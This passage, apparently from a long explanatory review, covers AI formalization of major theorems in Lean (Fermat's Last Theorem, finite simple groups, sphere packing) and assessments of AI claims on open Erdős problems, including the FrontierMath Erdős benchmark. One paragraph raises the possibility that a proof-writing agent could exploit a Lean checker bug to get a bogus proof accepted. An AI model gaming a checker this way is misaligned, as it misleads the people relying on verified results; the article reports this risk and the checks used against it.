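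This explanation is plausible, but the two groups' aims still conflicted. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. Her collaborators wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, and a finished proof in untidy code did little to help with either. Poiroux also overstates Gauss's role when he describes it as producing "the entire formalized proof". According to the paper he wrote with Hariharan's team, Gauss worked directly from the team's blueprint and Lean code.

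Dimension 24 was a better test of what Gauss could do on its own. Viazovska and four colleagues had solved that case with similar methods. Poiroux said that Math Inc gave Gauss only their paper, and that Gauss searched the literature for anything else it needed. Gauss finished in two weeks, writing about 120,000 lines of code. The completed work on dimension 8 probably made this easier, but nobody had to divide the proof into small lemmas first, which had been the main human contribution to the prime number theorem project five months earlier.

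### Axiom's formalizations

Axiom kept the blueprint when it formalized the theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues describe the work in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*. They first wrote an entry for every definition and lemma, listing the earlier results it used. AxiomProver then wrote the proofs, and people and software tools reorganized the code into a library. The proofs build on Mathlib and on Tao and Kontorovich's project, so the slower human work helped a company's AI. Hariharan is among the mathematical contributors.

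Axiom's largest project was the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists every finite simple group, including 26 exceptional ones that belong to no infinite family. The hard part is proving that the list is complete, which took about 100 mathematicians more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

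Axiom announced on October 26, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), that dozens of agents directed by its staff had formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The formalization has 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe the blueprint the agents started from and a final proof that draws on 715 papers and books. In September, 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reported that another team, mostly from Tsinghua University, was still far from formalizing the whole classification. That team's AI system had taken about seven months to formalize four of the major theorems.

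The project also found problems in the literature. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 more serious ones. The worst affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an essential part of the classification. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof was false, and the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a repair, which required a new theorem and built on Solomon's 1976 work.

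### General-purpose models and Fermat's Last Theorem

By then, models not built for formal proof had caught up with the specialists. In June 2026 an OpenAI model formalized the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which AI had also discovered. It wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as many as Mathlib had accumulated in nine years. The code included substantial results in algebraic number theory. Buzzard ran it on his own machine and concluded that very large bodies of AI-written mathematics were inevitable.

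A formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2, followed in September. Earlier in the year, Buzzard had told Ornes that a tool that could quickly formalize the proof might appear within five years. Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents had formalized it in 11 days, in 13 million lines.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform developed by a group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, much like a blueprint, but the agents wrote this one themselves. They also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people set some priorities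 but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line goal. The agents did build on human work, following a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof and adapting 106 files from two earlier Lean projects, one of them Buzzard's.

The Next Web estimated in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the output would have cost $300,000 at list prices. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million. In November Anthropic repeated the formalization with 1,000 agents, this time using general tools and a pre-release Claude Fable 5.2 (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). This took 30 hours, according to Imperatrice (2026) in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*. The September proof was already public, so the 30 hours can be compared with the time taken in September only if the new agents could not draw on that proof.

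### Speed, reliability and discovery

| Theorem | Starting material | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | Detailed human blueprint, some existing Lean files | 3 weeks | 25,000 |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Human blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean | 5 days | 60,000 added |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Research paper | 2 weeks | 120,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Published proof, 106 adapted Lean files | 11 days | 13 million |
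| Classification of finite simple groups | Published proofs and an initial blueprint | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Output rose from roughly 1,200 lines a day for the strong prime number theorem to more than a million for Fermat. Line counts exaggerate the progress because AI-written code is repetitive and the later projects ran many agents at once. But the amount of mathematics formalized also grew enormously, and people supplied much less of the detail.

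The bottleneck is now reading and organizing the code. Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat proof is not in a form Mathlib would accept. According to The Next Web, Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib, wrote on his blog that the library does not accept AI reviews and that human reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-written code. Mathlib already had about 3,000 proposed changes waiting.

How much a formalization adds to confidence depends on how sure mathematicians were before. It adds almost nothing for Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the proof and said the formal version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. But formalizing the classification, which no one person had read in full, exposed a false step in an essential argument.

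These proofs also make Lean's own correctness more important. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean 4.33.1 let a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. An agent trying to produce a proof that Lean accepts could, in principle, exploit such a bug. Anthropic ran two independent checkers on its proof, and Buzzard inspected about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs. He judged it extremely unlikely that the agents had cheated.

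None of this shows by itself that a system can discover mathematics. When an agent gets stuck on a published proof, breaking the step into smaller ones usually makes sense, because mathematicians have already found a route that works. With an open problem, the statement may be false, or no known method may be enough. Formalizing a known proof can still require new arguments. Anthropic's agents sometimes had to find a different argument for a step, and Axiom's project needed a new theorem where the literature was wrong. But those were local repairs to a plan that people had already made, and in Axiom's case two leading experts helped.

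Szegedy's date has held up better than his account of how AI would become good at mathematics. In July 2026 Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture showed language models' potential to become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had predicted. According to The Next Web, OpenAI announced in August that its Astra model had solved ten open problems, which meets Szegedy's test of solving problems that humans had failed to solve. It is less clear that formalizing the literature made this possible. General-purpose models became good at research at about the same time as they learned to formalize whole fields, and outsiders can't tell how much formal mathematics went into their training. Anthropic describes a more modest role for Lean, in which Claude checks whether it is on the right track by formalizing parts of a new proof while still working on it.

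## Open problems: the claims, the mathematicians' verdicts and controlled tests

The first claims about open problems mostly concerned questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website that marks each one as solved or open. "Open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution. Specialists have failed for decades to solve some of these problems, while others went unread in old papers.

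### Problem 124

At the end of November 2025, Harmonic's Vlad Tenev announced on X that Aristotle had proved Problem 124 without help. He said the problem had been open for almost 30 years and traced it to a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. Boris Alexeev had run the system.

The problem concerns numbers whose digits in some base are all 0 or 1. In base 3 these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on. Take several different bases d₁, d₂, …, all at least 3, with

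1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … ≥ 1

Erdős asked whether every large enough number is a sum of such numbers, one for each base. The bases must differ, but using base 3 twice shows the idea. The condition holds because ½ + ½ = 1. The base-3 digits 0, 1 and 2 can be written as 0 + 0, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1, so any number can be split digit by digit into two such numbers. For example, 5 is 12 in base 3, which splits into 11 and 01, or 4 and 1.

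The general proof is almost as short. It starts from a list of the powers of all the bases in increasing order, beginning with a 1 for each base. By Brown's criterion, a known result, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries if the list starts with 1 and each later entry x is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it. If dᵐ is the first power of d not listed before x, the earlier powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1) because dᵐ is at least x. Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

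The harder question in the 1996 paper excludes the smallest powers from the sums. Without the 1s, Brown's criterion fails at the first entry. The bases must also have no common factor, since two copies of base 3 would now produce only multiples of 3. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a public library of Lean statements called Formal Conjectures, states the two versions separately. In May 2026 it credited Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier version and nobody with the harder one.

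Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard wanted someone to check the Lean statement and the literature "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom confirmed that Aristotle's proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure collections from 1997. But he rated the problem as contest-level and suspected that it might have appeared in a contest, and so in the training data. He hadn't thought seriously about it himself and doubted that anyone had in 30 years.

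Harmonic was right that Aristotle had found a proof, but it had named the wrong problem. The Lean statement matched something Erdős had published, so this was not a misformalization. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it, which comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text could not have revealed.

### Problems 481, 480 and 333

Within days Aristotle also solved Problem 481, which Bloom again considered one of the easier problems on the list. The formal statement of Problem 480 was wrong, so proving it did not settle the question Erdős had asked.

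The claim about Problem 333 had a different weakness, because the problem had already been solved. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, spent December 2025 giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of 333 and said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto said it was the second time this had happened to him. The risk was already well known. In October, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site still listed as open.

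### Who solved Problem 728?

Barreto and Price had a more lasting success on January 4, 2026, with Problem 728, which asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Without further restrictions the question has trivial answers, so part of the work was deciding what Erdős intended. The proof shows that, for infinitely many n, the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of log n.

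Nat Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* explains the argument. A substitution reduces the problem to finding numbers m and k for which one binomial coefficient, C(m + k, k), divides another, C(2m, m). By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, adding m = 3 to itself in base 2 gives 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof therefore uses an m that produces many carries in every small prime base, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. A counting argument shows that such an m exists between M and 2M when M is large, because the bad choices are too rare to fill that range.

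GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, Aristotle produced the formal proof and Barreto operated both. Sothanaphan calls 728 the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system", meaning the two programs together. The write-up's subtitle mentions only Aristotle's Lean proof, which could give Harmonic too much credit for the discovery. The formal proof was still useful because readers didn't have to rely on the judgment of GPT-5.2 or of Price, who told Quanta Magazine that he couldn't verify such solutions himself.

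"Autonomously" also needs some qualification. The pair had learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier than they were. The AI proof was the first to address 728 explicitly, but it used familiar tools and its argument was close to existing work. The number theorist Carl Pomerance later published a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve the problem.

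### The startups after January

Amateurs using public chatbots then did better than the startups on Bloom's list. Without knowing its history, Price gave ChatGPT Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, ChatGPT produced what looked like a solution, and experts quickly took an interest. Jared Duker Lichtman of Math Inc, who had already worked on the problem, published a joint paper on it in May with Tao, Price, Barreto and others. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates, despite the attention of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups.

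Axiom has better evidence for its claims than Harmonic had for its claim about Erdős Problem 124, because journals have accepted papers containing Axiom's proofs. Those acceptances don't show how many problems Axiom tried. Math Inc's main results are still formalizations of known theorems.

### Tao's objections

Terence Tao raised general objections to such announcements in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what the computing cost. They don't publish the prompts, which may contain a mathematician's ideas. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

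All of these apply to the Erdős claims of the previous winter. Aristotle's solutions to 124 and 481 came with no list of the problems it had failed on. Forum member Andy Jiang asked why Harmonic wasn't running Aristotle on the entire collection. Bloom answered that people probably were, but that each problem took a few hours and AI would make progress on almost none of them. Joseph Myers proposed testing systems on everything in Formal Conjectures and publishing the failures and misformalizations as well as the successes.

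The objection that AI proofs overlap with the literature is the hardest to settle, because overlap is a matter of degree. A model that retrieves a proof has discovered nothing, but human mathematicians also solve problems by combining known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even famous problems can turn out to need only a small change to an existing technique.

### Google DeepMind's tests

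Google DeepMind ran two large tests in 2026. In January, a team it led reported using Gemini to evaluate 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

The May test was close to what Myers had proposed. A different DeepMind team ran an agent on all 353 open Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures and reported that it had resolved 9, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven different problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Whether the agent had resolved a fifth depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind. For the other two, it had proved only some of the parts or a variant, and the main problems were still open.

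### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, designed FrontierMath Erdős to remove most of these doubts. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult, drawn from 65 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Epoch's AI tools produced 18 of the Lean statements, which Bloom reviewed, and the other 50 came from Formal Conjectures.

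Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean. The model has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement and has used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom requirement excludes `native_decide`, so two of Aristotle's 2025 IMO proofs, which used it, would have failed.

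GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, resolved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more:

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 |
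| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colors if removing very few edges makes any finite part two-colorable? | No, if "very few" is strict enough | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Must the pairwise sums of n numbers have many more than log n prime factors between them? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the largest number of edges in a graph that avoids a fixed two-colorable graph grow like n^α, for every rational α from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

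Only Problems 74 and 126 count toward the 3%. Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive integers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and their largest member is half of 2⁴. Erdős thought that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

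The scored run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but exhaust its budget formalizing it, especially where Mathlib has gaps.

Epoch did not test any system from Harmonic, Math Inc or Axiom. The statements and testing code are public, so the companies could run the benchmark themselves. Until they do, there is no controlled comparison between their systems and the general-purpose models on these problems.

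The original scores soon became a poor guide to what AI could solve. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them.

### The larger results

OpenAI had taken the lead on open problems in May, when one of its unreleased models disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies.

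In a companion paper, nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. None of the startups' Erdős results had received this kind of response.

In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on problems with no progress on their main question for at least a decade.

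On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of everything it tried, and proved special cases of another 27% of the 372. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. These figures address Tao's objections about failures and cost better than Harmonic's announcements did. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, so the extent of human guidance is still mostly unclear.

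The most celebrated result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how much the number of primes up to x can differ from the integral formula that Math Inc's Gauss formalized in 2025. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros have real part ½. The October proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. Alex Kontorovich said a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result, so its cost can't be estimated from the three-hour average.

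The release also drew on existing mathematics. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a trick from his work had appeared in solutions to two very different problems. The overlap made the results more impressive to Sauer, who said he was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

Six weeks later Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the proof was a collaboration, unlike the unit distance result. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, with no paper.

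### Specialized systems and machine checking

These results count heavily against the idea that companies specializing in formal proof would lead on open problems. The general-purpose models that overtook them could find arguments in ordinary language, draw on distant fields and formalize the proofs in Lean later. Problem 728 had already followed this pattern on a small scale, when GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the idea and Aristotle checked it. Formal checking also stopped being a specialty of these companies once OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could write long Lean proofs themselves.

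Harmonic's argument that long AI proofs would need machine checking has held up much better. The unit distance proof in May didn't need it, because experts could read one paper. But grading by hand is already slow for modest numbers of proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the second round of First Proof, a test that uses unpublished results from mathematicians' own research, needed thirty referees for 39 submissions. OpenAI's October release was far larger, and only 42% of its results came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

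At that point nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements in the release matched the original problems. This is a small worry for the zeta function result, because its statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case for machine checking, which let mathematicians be sure that the hypothesis was true before they had a paper explaining why. No referee could have read the proof's 17 million lines, but the Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean endorsed it the day after Alpöge announced it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that the Lean community's blog expressed "full confidence" in the proof.
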